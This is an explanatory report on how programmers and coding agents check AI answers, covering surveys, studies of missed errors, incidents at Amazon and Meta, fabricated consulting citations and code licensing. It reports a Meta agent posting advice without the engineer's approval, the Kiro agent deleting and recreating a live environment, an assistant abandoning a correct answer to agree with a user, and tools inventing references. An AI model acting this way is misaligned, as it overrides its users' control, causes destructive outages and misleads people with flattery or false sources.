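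The sessions do show how agents used the project's own files. After a failed test, build or command, agents first read documentation in only 5.4% of 2,034 cases. They first read code in 31.0% and tried the same thing again in 19.9%. Gao and Chen also found no case of an agent explicitly checking its code against the documentation, though an agent could have done so in its reasoning without leaving a trace. Agents tested less often than usual in the three steps after consulting documentation.

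### Tracing an agent's answer

Suppose an agent replaces `append` with `concat`, and a colleague asks why. The record may show that the agent read `AGENTS.md`, opened an old plan, changed the line and ran the program. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that such records often list what an agent did without showing which source supports each claim, and calls for every key claim to be linked to specific evidence. Opening a file just before a change doesn't prove that the agent used it, because the fix may have come from training.

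How far back a reader can trace a fix depends on what the agent relied on. A web page may give an author, a date and a version. An instruction file usually has a history of changes, but a person may not have written the relevant line. Gao and Chen also examined about 33,000 sets of changes that agents had proposed to public projects, and found that 692 of these sets changed an `AGENTS.md` file. A working note traces back to another model's output, which may have no recorded source. If the fix came from training, the reader can't trace it to a source.

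Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. One agent may write in its notes that a library is safe to use, and a second may copy this into the project's instructions. A third agent that reads both files finds what look like two agreeing sources, although both come from the same unsupported statement. Without a record of where the code came from, nobody can tell who wrote it either, which can matter if the original license requires credit.

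A missing source matters most when an agent chooses a library or security setting for reasons that the programmer can't test by running the program. The programmer may find good reasons for the choice, but they may not be the agent's reasons.

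## Do programmers check the answers they get?

Most programmers say they are cautious with AI answers and check or change them before use. But people often accepted the wrong answers that researchers gave them. In the most detailed study of programmers, all 12 participants ran some of the code and still missed about two in five wrong answers. That study was small and used an early version of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how errors get past people than of how often this happens now.

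### What people say about trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how much people trust the output of AI tools and agents in their work. The 14,304 people who responded chose one of six answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
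| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most popular survey response describes an unusual kind of trust, because someone who has verified an assistant's answer no longer needs to trust it. Waters (2026), writing about the previous year's survey, concluded that developers "trust but verify" by default. That may be true, but responses about trust don't measure how often or how carefully developers check what an assistant tells them.

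### Did trust really jump from 31% to 87%?

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output in 2026. The figure a year earlier was 31%, but the two aren't comparable because both the question and the possible answers changed.

The 2025 survey asked whether people trusted the accuracy of the output. The 87% for 2026 includes everyone who chose an answer beginning with "I trust it", even the one limited to low-risk tasks. A programmer who thinks AI is often wrong but is happy to use it for throwaway scripts could have reported distrust in 2025 and trust in 2026 without changing their mind. If only the two answers about "many tasks" count as trust, the 2026 figure is 23%, which would be a fall from 2025.

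The 31% figure is also puzzling. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust at 29% that year, down from 40%. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share who *distrusted* the accuracy of AI in 2024, so the company may have mixed up the two figures.

Even the 2024 and 2025 surveys aren't exactly comparable. Stack Overflow says that a neutral option introduced in 2025 shifted some of the answers, which could explain part of the fall in trust. But a neutral option should also have drawn people away from distrust, and distrust rose from 31% to 46%, so that increase was probably real. Our World in Data notes that the 2026 survey stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, which is another problem for comparisons limited to professionals.

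Answers to a simpler question, about people's general attitude to AI tools, have varied less. The share with a favorable view fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026, which looks like a slight recovery rather than a near-tripling of confidence.

Trust in AI output also depends on more than the tools. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted it, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany, although developers in all three countries could use much the same models.

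### Do people want sources, or use them?

In the 2026 survey, 13,945 people answered a question about how important it is for AI answers to name their sources. About 52% called it very important, 27% important and 14% somewhat important, for a total of 93%. The question was about importance, although Stack Overflow presents the result as the way people verify AI answers. People can say that sources matter without taking the time to open them.

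There is less evidence on what people do with sources. The 16% who visit Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer were a smaller share than in 2025, but this figure leaves out programmers who check as often as they always did and those who go straight to the official documentation. When people need a specific answer, 72% turn to the people they work with, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation, so a lot of checking may happen where no website would record it.

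### How people say they check

For *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), Al Haque, LaToza and colleagues surveyed 128 software practitioners and interviewed 17. They found that AI assistants had shifted the work of checking from the community to the individual. On a public forum, one person's correction helps everyone who reads the thread later, but an assistant writes a new answer for each person, who has to check it alone.

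Several interviewees described how they checked answers. One asked ChatGPT about argparse, a Python library for reading command-line options, and found that the official documentation contained context and earlier steps that the answer had left out. Running the code might not have revealed the omission, because what the answer did include could still have been correct.

Other programmers compared answers from several AI assistants to find conflicts. One found "a whole pile of issues" this way and thought that different assistants' hallucinations didn't compound. Disagreement between assistants is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because models from different companies sometimes invent the same package names.

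Asking the same assistant again can make things worse. One person got a correct answer, but the assistant then changed its answer to match what the person was saying. The person said, "So now I don't know when to trust it."

Some programmers had also stopped using their colleagues as a check. One interviewee said that the workplace chat channels for questions about Python and web development had mostly gone silent, because people would rather ask AI than reveal what they didn't know. This seems to conflict with the 72% who turn to colleagues for specific answers, but people may ask colleagues only about their own company's code. Most of the people Al Haque and colleagues surveyed had no more than five years of professional experience, so the findings may not apply to senior developers.

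Two surveys from 2025 are reassuring. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) asked 131 software professionals how they use AI for coding. Most said they modify the generated code, ask for explanations or use the assistant for ideas while writing the code themselves. A minority said they copy and paste code directly. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (Akhoroz and Yildirim, 2025) surveyed 143 students in a game development course and concluded that programmers refine their questions and compare outputs rather than passively accept answers. Some students avoided AI altogether, and one preferred documentation or "a forum of actual developers" for specific questions.

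Some of these habits aren't verification. A programmer can rename the variables in a generated function and fit it into a program without noticing that its logic is wrong. Rephrasing a question may produce an answer that sounds better but is no more accurate. People may also be more likely to remember the times they were careful, though two of the programmers Yen and colleagues interviewed admitted to skipping checks.

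### Twelve people and ChatGPT's wrong answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested both ChatGPT's answers and the people who read them. They put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. The sample was balanced by popularity, age and type (conceptual, how-to or debugging). The researchers then compared ChatGPT's answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources.

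Just over half of the answers (52%) contained incorrect information. One wrong statement was enough for an answer to count, so some of these answers could still be useful. Errors were more common for the least-viewed questions (58%) than for the most popular ones (45%), and for questions posted after ChatGPT's release (58%) than for older ones (47%).

The most common problem was a conceptual error, such as misunderstanding the question, which appeared in 54% of the wrong answers. For example, someone asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. The code in the question pointed to a fault in the page's upload control, but ChatGPT suggested checking file paths and other unrelated settings. About 36% of the wrong answers contained a factual error and 28% had faulty code; some had more than one kind of error. Nearly half of the code errors were mistakes in logic, and only 2% were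 syntax errors, which a programmer would notice immediately.

To see whether programmers would spot such errors, Kabir and colleagues recruited seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. The researchers chose eight of the questions, including five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer from Stack Overflow, unlabelled and in the same format. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. They could run code and search the web, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question. Each person had 20 minutes and completed about five questions.

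Participants failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so knowing that an answer came from an AI evidently didn't keep them from believing it.

The programmers also tried to check the answers. Ten of the 12 looked for flaws in the reasoning, and seven read documentation or searched for terms they didn't know. All 12 copied code from at least one answer and tested it.

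The 39% is a rough estimate because the participants rated ChatGPT's answers only 56 times, and probably about 35 of those answers were wrong. The true rate could easily be from a quarter to more than half.

The setting could have made people either more or less careful than usual. They knew their task was to judge correctness, which probably made them more suspicious. But they had only about four minutes for each pair of answers, and the problems weren't their own. At work, a programmer who tries a wrong fix will often find that the bug is still there.

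Kabir and colleagues also gave the newer GPT-4 a sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly, and it got only six right. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 52% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons people missed the errors may have changed less.

### Why wrong answers get through

Seven of the 12 participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and thorough and were easy to read. Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT used 24% more words that express causes, such as "because", and 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps". Some of its answers included assurances that a change "will certainly fix it". Human answers more often included warnings about side effects.

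An assistant can also understate a problem. One programmer interviewed by Al Haque and colleagues used AI to review code and found that it correctly pointed out missing error handling, but presented adding it as a possible improvement when it was essential. The tone of an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right or how much it matters.

People who get only one answer also have nothing to compare it with. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to make five choices, each between two cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Participants used either a search engine or an AI tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly.

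The last pair of cars was chosen because the AI tool tended to get one of them wrong. For the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, it tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the car with the most space seem to have the least. The tool's users tended to believe the wrong information, but when its information was reliable, they chose about as accurately as the search group and took less time.

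Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that one would have rejected after a reasonable check. Participants could easily have checked, since they were allowed up to ten searches for each pair, but they earned $4 whatever they chose, so they had little reason to. A page of search results might have shown them two different figures for the same car without any extra effort.

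In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used color to highlight information in the AI answers that might be wrong. People then spotted far more of the errors and made better decisions. Many could evidently catch the mistake once the highlighting drew their attention to it, which suggests that the main problem was not knowing where to look.

Time is another obstacle. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in various office and professional jobs. People who didn't examine an answer critically gave reasons such as time pressure or the limits of their job, and some hadn't thought it necessary. Kabir and colleagues found that people often missed errors when checking would have meant running the code in a proper editor or reading long documentation.

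Lee and colleagues also found that people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This doesn't prove that confidence in AI makes people careless. They may check less when the AI is reliable or a mistake would do little harm, which is often sensible. A record of edits can't show how carefully people checked, because someone who leaves an answer unchanged may have read it closely and judged it good enough. If confidence does reduce checking, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people would see fewer mistakes and stop expecting them.

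Finally, some people don't know enough to judge the answer. Participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues had trouble improving AI responses on unfamiliar subjects. Half of the participants in Kabir and colleagues' study blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they missed. That study found no significant link between how well people knew a topic and whether they missed an error, but its 12 participants could easily have been too few to reveal one. If knowledge does matter, answers are hardest to check on unfamiliar subjects, where people are most tempted to use an assistant. Relying on assistants may also slow the learning that would make checking easier.

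### Is running the code a better check than reading a forum?

Programmers can arguably check AI answers better than they checked web pages. Running the code shows what it does now, on the programmer's own computer and with their own data, whereas a high score on Stack Overflow shows only that other people found an answer useful, perhaps years ago and with a different version of the software. Votes did not guarantee quality, and one of the developers interviewed by Liu, Kittur and Myers used Stack Overflow answers without even looking at them. A coding agent can also run the code before anyone sees it, so this check may happen more often than it used to.

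For the claim that a line of code works, this argument is convincing. But a typical answer contains other claims as well, and a quick run can leave them untested. The claims below might all appear in answers about the pandas error or in the same programmer's later questions:

| Claim | What a quick run shows |
|---|---|
| This line adds a row to the table | Whether it does so with the installed version and this data |
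| Version 2.0.0 removed `append` | Only that `append` is missing from the installed version |
| `_append` is a good replacement | That it works today, but not whether the maintainers will keep it |
| `concat` is fast enough inside a loop | Little, unless the test is as large as the real job |
| The program also handles empty tables | Nothing, unless someone tries an empty table |
| It is safe to turn off the certificate check | Nothing, since the connection works either way |
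| This library is the best choice for the project | Very little |

A forum thread can help with several of these. For example, Mozway's warning about loops concerned a problem that a programmer testing only three rows would not have noticed. Reading a thread was a weak way to check whether the code worked, but it could reveal problems the reader hadn't thought to test for.

Running the suggested code can also make a wrong explanation look right. Suppose an assistant blames a crash on a damaged file and suggests code that reloads the file and restarts a connection. If the connection was the real problem, the crash will stop, but the programmer may go on believing that the file was damaged and look in the wrong place the next time the connection fails.

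Some code is dangerous to test by running it. A command that deletes the wrong files does its damage the first time it runs, and so does one that installs a malicious package published under a name that a model invented. The programmer has to check such commands before running them.

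## What happened when engineers acted on wrong AI advice at work?

In March 2026, an engineer at Amazon and an employee at Meta each followed wrong technical advice from an AI tool. The mistake at Amazon contributed to an incident on its shopping site, and the one at Meta gave employees access to sensitive data they weren't authorized to see. Neither company says that its tool made the harmful change itself. Consulting firms have also delivered reports with references that AI tools apparently made up. These cases became public because the damage was visible or someone outside the company noticed, so they are better evidence of how bad advice gets through than of how often it does.

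### Amazon and the outdated wiki

On March 11, Amazon published a blog post disputing a Financial Times report about recent outages on its shopping site. A weekly operations meeting had reviewed several incidents from about a week. Amazon says that none of them involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, it says, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

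The post omits what the engineer was trying to do, what the tool recommended and how much damage followed. The word "inferred" suggests that the wiki didn't contain the advice itself. The tool may have drawn an outdated conclusion from a description of how a system used to work.

Amazon also says the cause "was unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user error affect more than it should have. That may explain why the error spread, but the error began with an AI tool's advice.

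Press reports describe a wider problem at Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that four serious incidents hit the company's shopping site in one week. A document prepared for a meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting took place. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or removing one that it couldn't support. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the systems behind the site, acknowledged to staff that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

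According to the headline of Roytburg's article, the wiki advice crashed the website, but the article doesn't link the advice to a particular outage. The longest outage, on March 5, lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that user complaints peaked at about 22,000 and that Amazon attributed the problem to "a software code deployment". NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that someone had changed a live system without formal approval and that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Neither account mentions AI advice.

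An outage on March 2 is a more likely match. Customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the site produced about 1.6 million errors and lost 120,000 orders. NDTV reports that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. If the meeting covered this outage, and Amazon is right that only one of the incidents involved AI, the advice from the wiki probably contributed to the outage, but neither Amazon nor NDTV says so.

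After the outages, Amazon reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two people to review it. The reported rules apply to changes to those systems whether or not the engineer used AI, so they don't necessarily contradict Amazon's statement that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon also denied requiring senior staff to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers.

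### Meta and the forum answer

There is a fuller account of what happened at Meta. The Information broke the story after seeing internal messages and the incident report, and Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton later gave details to The Verge. The events went as follows:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze the question.
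3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. It was supposed to show the answer only to the engineer.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. For almost two hours, employees could access company and user data that they weren't authorized to see.

Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. The Verge doesn't say what the question was or what the agent advised.

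Clayton pointed out that the agent had only answered a question, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. But The Verge notes that a human might have tested the answer further before sharing it. The agent also posted the answer before the engineer had approved it, which removed a chance to check it. The engineer might not have caught the mistake, though, and it isn't clear whether they intended to post the answer anyway.

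The employee who followed the advice knew it came from an AI. The post had a footer labeling it as AI-generated, and Clayton says the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew. Most of the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment could also tell which answers came from ChatGPT, but still missed many of the errors. A label like this is a warning to be careful, but it doesn't show what to check, which document the answer relied on, or whether anyone had tried it.

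### Where could someone have stopped the mistake?

Both incidents went through the same stages, though the companies have left some of them unexplained:

| Stage | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An outdated wiki | Unknown |
| Inference | The tool drew wrong advice from the wiki | The agent produced a wrong answer |
| Presentation | Unknown whether the tool showed the page or its date | On a forum, labeled as AI-generated, without approval |
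| Decision | An engineer followed the advice | An employee followed the advice |
| Permissions | Systems let one team's error spread | One employee's action could expose data to others |
| Damage | An incident of unknown size on the shopping site | Almost two hours of unauthorized access |

A link to the wiki page and the date of its last edit would probably have helped more at Amazon, because they would have given the engineer a reason to ask whether the page was still correct. Perhaps the tool did show these and the engineer ignored them. An edit date can also mislead, since someone may have corrected a spelling mistake last week on a page whose instructions are three years old. And if the tool drew a bad conclusion from the page, the engineer would have had to read the page itself to notice. Keeping the wiki up to date would have removed the problem earlier.

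At Meta, whether a source would have helped depends on why the agent's answer was wrong. If the agent relied on an old document, the document's date might have exposed the mistake. If it answered from its training or misread a current document, a date would not have helped, and a link to a current official page might have made the wrong answer more convincing.

A second reader could have caught either kind of error, but only if they knew the system well enough. At Meta, the engineer who consulted the agent was the obvious person to read the answer first. At Amazon, a colleague who had worked on the system recently might have known that the wiki was out of date. A reviewer who only asked the same AI tool to check the advice could easily have got the same wrong answer from the same page.

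Limiting how much of a system an engineer can change at first reduces the damage from wrong advice, even if nobody notices that the advice is wrong. This applies whether the advice came from an AI assistant, a forum or a colleague. Amazon's own explanation suggests that such limits could have kept the incident small.

An AI tool can do harm without special access if someone who has that access follows its advice. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, made this point about Meta in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Companies that restrict what an agent can do on its own therefore also need to consider what their employees can do with its answers.

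### Invented references in consulting reports

A false footnote doesn't produce an error message, as wrong code often does, so it can stay in a report until someone tries to find the source.

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte. The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, a government system for enforcing welfare requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the report was "full of fabricated references" and alerted the media. The revised version removed made-up quotes attributed to a federal judge and references to nonexistent reports by experts in law and software engineering. It also disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system.

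Papers released by the department, DEWR, include a journalist's question about works credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, in a Deloitte report. One reference had a plausible title about the welfare state, a publisher, a year and page numbers. Such details make a reference look as though somebody has checked it. An outside academic uncovered the problem after Deloitte had delivered the report and the government had published it.

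A similar problem came to light in Canada the same year. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a Deloitte report for a provincial government on the shortage of nurses and doctors that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Deloitte Canada replied that "AI was not used to write the report" and that it had used AI only for a limited part of the work, according to Entrepreneur's *This Government Paid Deloitte $1 Million for a Report*. Even limited use can do a lot of damage if it includes the references, because readers rely on them to check the rest of the report.

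In 2026, reviewers found similar problems in reports that other large firms had published:

- Sixteen of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty programs were to nonexistent sources, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*.
- Only five of the 45 citations in a KPMG report pointed accurately to real sources, while 28 gave altered titles or false details for a real source, as EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* reports.
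- PwC is believed to have published several reports with fabricated citations between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*.
- Accenture faces allegations that one of its papers contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies, writes Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*.

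The EY and KPMG counts come from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text and benefits from such discoveries. Its judgment that AI wrote a passage is uncertain, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists. There is also evidence that the KPMG report's problems went beyond its footnotes. Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS, Transport for London and the UK's National Health Service, which all appeared in the report, disputed some of its findings as false or misleading.

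Unlike in the incidents at Amazon and Meta, it isn't clear that any reader acted on the false information these firms delivered or published. A recommendation can still be sound if one of its references is fake, but the reader can't use that reference to check it. EMARKETER also points out that AI models may train on such reports, so a false claim could later appear in another assistant's answer, attributed to a well-known firm.

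### Who is responsible for acting on AI advice?

In practice, responsibility falls on the person who acts on the AI's advice or the firm that delivers it. Professional rules can make this explicit. According to ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the licensed engineer remains responsible for engineering decisions however the firm uses AI.

In October 2025, Deloitte apologized as a firm to its client, the head of the Australian department, and agreed to refund part of its fee (Deloitte, 2025). Inside a company, no client can demand an apology, and the employer largely decides how to explain what happened. Clayton said the problem wouldn't have occurred "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". Amazon called its incident a user error, though it also blamed its own systems.

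Amazon had given the same explanation for an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division. In December 2025, engineers reportedly let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes to a live system, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption. Amazon said someone had set the access permissions incorrectly and the same thing could have happened with any tool, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Kiro was acting rather than giving advice, but the dispute over blame was much the same.

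Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of protecting the reputation of its AI tools by blaming its engineers. Quinn argues that the company has laid off thousands of people and pushed the rest to use AI, and then faults them for not supervising it properly. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects to the way Amazon explains its outages, but doesn't think the outages are unusual or that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous. GeekWire notes that Amazon also sells such tools to customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer user error as the explanation.

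"User error" is a poor explanation of why the mistake happened, although Amazon has a fair point that somebody has to decide whether to follow a tool's advice and that the tool can't be held to account. After the AWS incident, Amazon required a colleague to review access to live systems, which suggests that one person's judgment had not been enough protection. Reviews take staff time, and Roytburg reports that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

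Engineers can reasonably be expected to check a risky change before making it. Their employer decides how much time they have to do so, which tools they use and how far one mistake can spread. If a tool hides the age of its sources, its designers are also partly responsible.

### Is AI advice worse than advice from colleagues?

Nobody can tell from these cases whether AI advice is riskier than colleagues' advice, because no one has counted how often people follow advice from each source. Suppose that in one month, a company's engineers act on AI advice 100,000 times and on colleagues' advice 20,000 times, and that each source leads to one serious incident. The AI advice would then be five times safer per use. If the engineers had acted on AI advice only 4,000 times, it would be five times more dangerous, but the news reports about the AI incident would look the same.

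News coverage probably makes AI advice look worse than colleagues' advice, because an engineer who breaks something by following a colleague's bad advice rarely makes headlines. Quinn notes that AWS usually reports ordinary outages in a short notice and, as far as Quinn could recall, had never publicly demanded a correction to coverage of one. But most bad AI advice at work probably never becomes public, because it only wastes a few hours or a colleague catches it in time.

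Incident databases have the same problem when they rely on press reports. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* is an AI-generated entry based on news articles. It calls the agent "Meta's OpenClaw", although Clayton had said only that it was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

Surveys of companies don't settle the question either. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organizations said they had experienced outages because of AI code. That figure is about code, not advice, and doesn't show how many outages each organization had. Nearly any large organization has probably also had outages because of code written by people.

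Court cases provide a better count of AI errors because decisions are often public and opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's references. Fortune (2026) reports that legal cases involving AI hallucinations rose from two or three a month to about five a day within roughly a year, at least a fiftyfold increase. Lawyers may also have used AI far more often by the end of that year, so these figures don't show how often AI is wrong. There is no similar count of mistakes from AI advice that engineers follow inside companies.

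## What happens to the people and sites that wrote the original answers?

The people who wrote the answers and code that AI models learned from rarely get credit when a model repeats their work, and fewer of them now contribute in public. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, newcomers are about half as likely as before to stay for a year. The maker of one popular open-source tool has lost most of its revenue, although more people use the tool than ever. It is much less certain that these losses will make future AI models worse, because models can also learn from documentation, source code and test runs.

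### What the licenses require

Stack Overflow publishes its users' posts under a Creative Commons license called CC BY-SA. As *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (2018) explains, anyone may copy and adapt a post if they credit the original and publish anything based on it under a compatible license. The second condition, called share-alike, works poorly for software because programmers rarely use Creative Commons licenses for it, and in 2018, when version 3.0 of CC BY-SA applied to the site, no license outside the Creative Commons family counted as compatible.

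These duties don't apply to every copied line, because copyright generally doesn't protect code that is very short or can sensibly be written in only one way. The one-line `concat` fix is probably free to use, but a forty-line function from the same site may not be.

Programmers often ignored Stack Overflow's license before they had AI assistants. In *Attribution Required* (2017), Baltes, Kiefer and Diehl found that at least two thirds of the Java snippets copied from Stack Overflow into GitHub projects carried no attribution. In the survey for *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), 74 of 87 Stack Overflow visitors didn't know about the license when they copied code, and 62% never gave credit. Two thirds never checked whether the license conflicted with their project's, and 9% said reusing snippets had caused them legal problems.

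Still, a programmer who wanted to comply could credit the thread with a link above the copied code. Someone who gets the same function from a model's training usually can't, because the model keeps no record of which texts shaped its answer. A retrieved link solves this problem only if the code came from the linked page.

### How often do models repeat existing code?

The measured rate of copying depends heavily on the model and on how hard researchers try to make it repeat existing material. In a test of 14 models from before 2025, even the best ones produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source code in 0.9% to 2.0% of cases. Most of the models also failed to give accurate license information for that code.

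Two tests from late 2026 show that some current models can repeat much more. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models the first 40% of code passages from public projects and counted how often they continued them almost word for word (a similarity of at least 0.9). Claude Opus 5.5 did so 19.2% of the time, Claude Fable 5 15.1% and Claude Opus 5 14.1%, though Opus 5 refused a third of the requests. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models ranged from 1.7% to 9.7%. Their rates were about the same for code written after their training cutoffs, which they can't have memorized, so their matches may just reflect predictable code.

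*E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents rebuild 186 public projects from specifications, and measured the share of 12-token sequences in their code that also appeared in the original. (A token is a small unit of code, such as a name or a bracket.) More than half of the sequences matched on 24 to 30 projects each for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but on none for eight other models. The two tests gave conflicting results for Opus 4.8, which repeated only 4.9% of the passages in the other test.

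Neither figure estimates how often programmers receive copied code at work, because few people paste in the first 40% of somebody else's function or ask for a copy of an existing project. The tests also counted resemblance, not license breaches.

Some assistants can check whether the code they have written matches existing code. GitHub Copilot, for example, can compare a suggestion and the code around it with an index of public GitHub repositories. The user can block matching suggestions, or see the repositories that contain the same code and their licenses. Separate tools do similar work. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes one that looks for the likely origin and license of generated code, and OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) presents research that used the code-scanning platform SCANOSS.

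A match shows where the same text exists, which isn't necessarily where the model learned it. Many repositories may contain the same function, including some that copied it without its license. An index of GitHub will also miss a Stack Overflow answer unless somebody has put its code in a repository.

Text matching can also miss code that a model has rewritten. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) therefore used coding agents to test whether a generated function did the same thing as one from the training data, even if the code was written differently. Such a tool might identify more of the people whose ideas a model reused, but a match wouldn't necessarily mean that the user owes them anything, since copyright protects how code is written and not what it does.

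### Doe v. GitHub

In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot. They had published code under open-source licenses, which commonly require every copy to include the author's name, the copyright notice, and the license text. Their complaint gave examples in which Copilot reproduced their code almost exactly but left out this information.

On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of one of the programmers' three remaining claims. The claim rested on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing copyright information such as an author's name from a work. The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But Miller (2026), writing for the three judges in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, explained that Copilot creates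 a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

By this reasoning, someone removes copyright information by photocopying a page and cutting off the author's name, but not by writing out the page from memory without the name. Writing it out may still infringe the author's copyright, but that claim wasn't before the court. The programmers had also made an argument about the "input" to the models, which the court refused to consider because they had forfeited it.

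In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomes the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, and calls the lawsuit an attempt to turn a narrow rule into a new source of copyright liability. The ruling closes off what looked like the most direct route for programmers who want credit, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers.

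The complaint also contains two breach-of-contract claims, which the court didn't decide in this appeal. So the ruling doesn't establish that an AI company may ignore an open-source license, and it doesn't cover a programmer who publishes a long copied function without the notice its license requires.

### Who has stopped contributing?

Credit was also one of the rewards for answering, since votes raised an author's reputation score. Someone who reads a version of the answer in an AI chat cannot vote on the original there.

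Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), less established users tended to leave first, but the departure rate of high-reputation users kept rising and began to catch up. If, for example, 10% of less established users left every month while the monthly rate for experts rose from 2% to 6%, experts would be leaving at three times their earlier rate but would still be less likely to leave than the other group. The pattern the article describes therefore doesn't fully support its claim that experts are leaving disproportionately.

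Ching's explanation is "signal compression". When AI answers look about as good as an expert's, the expert's effort no longer stands out, so the expert has less reason to make it. This is plausible for people who answered partly to build a reputation. If it is right, experts should have left fastest in subjects where AI answers are most convincing, but the article reports no comparison across subjects.

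The News International also concludes that AI, rather than strict moderation, was the main reason experts left. The timing alone can't show this, because high-reputation users reportedly began withdrawing faster in 2022 and ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30 of that year, though Copilot was already in use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* points out that newcomers had long found the site's culture dismissive.

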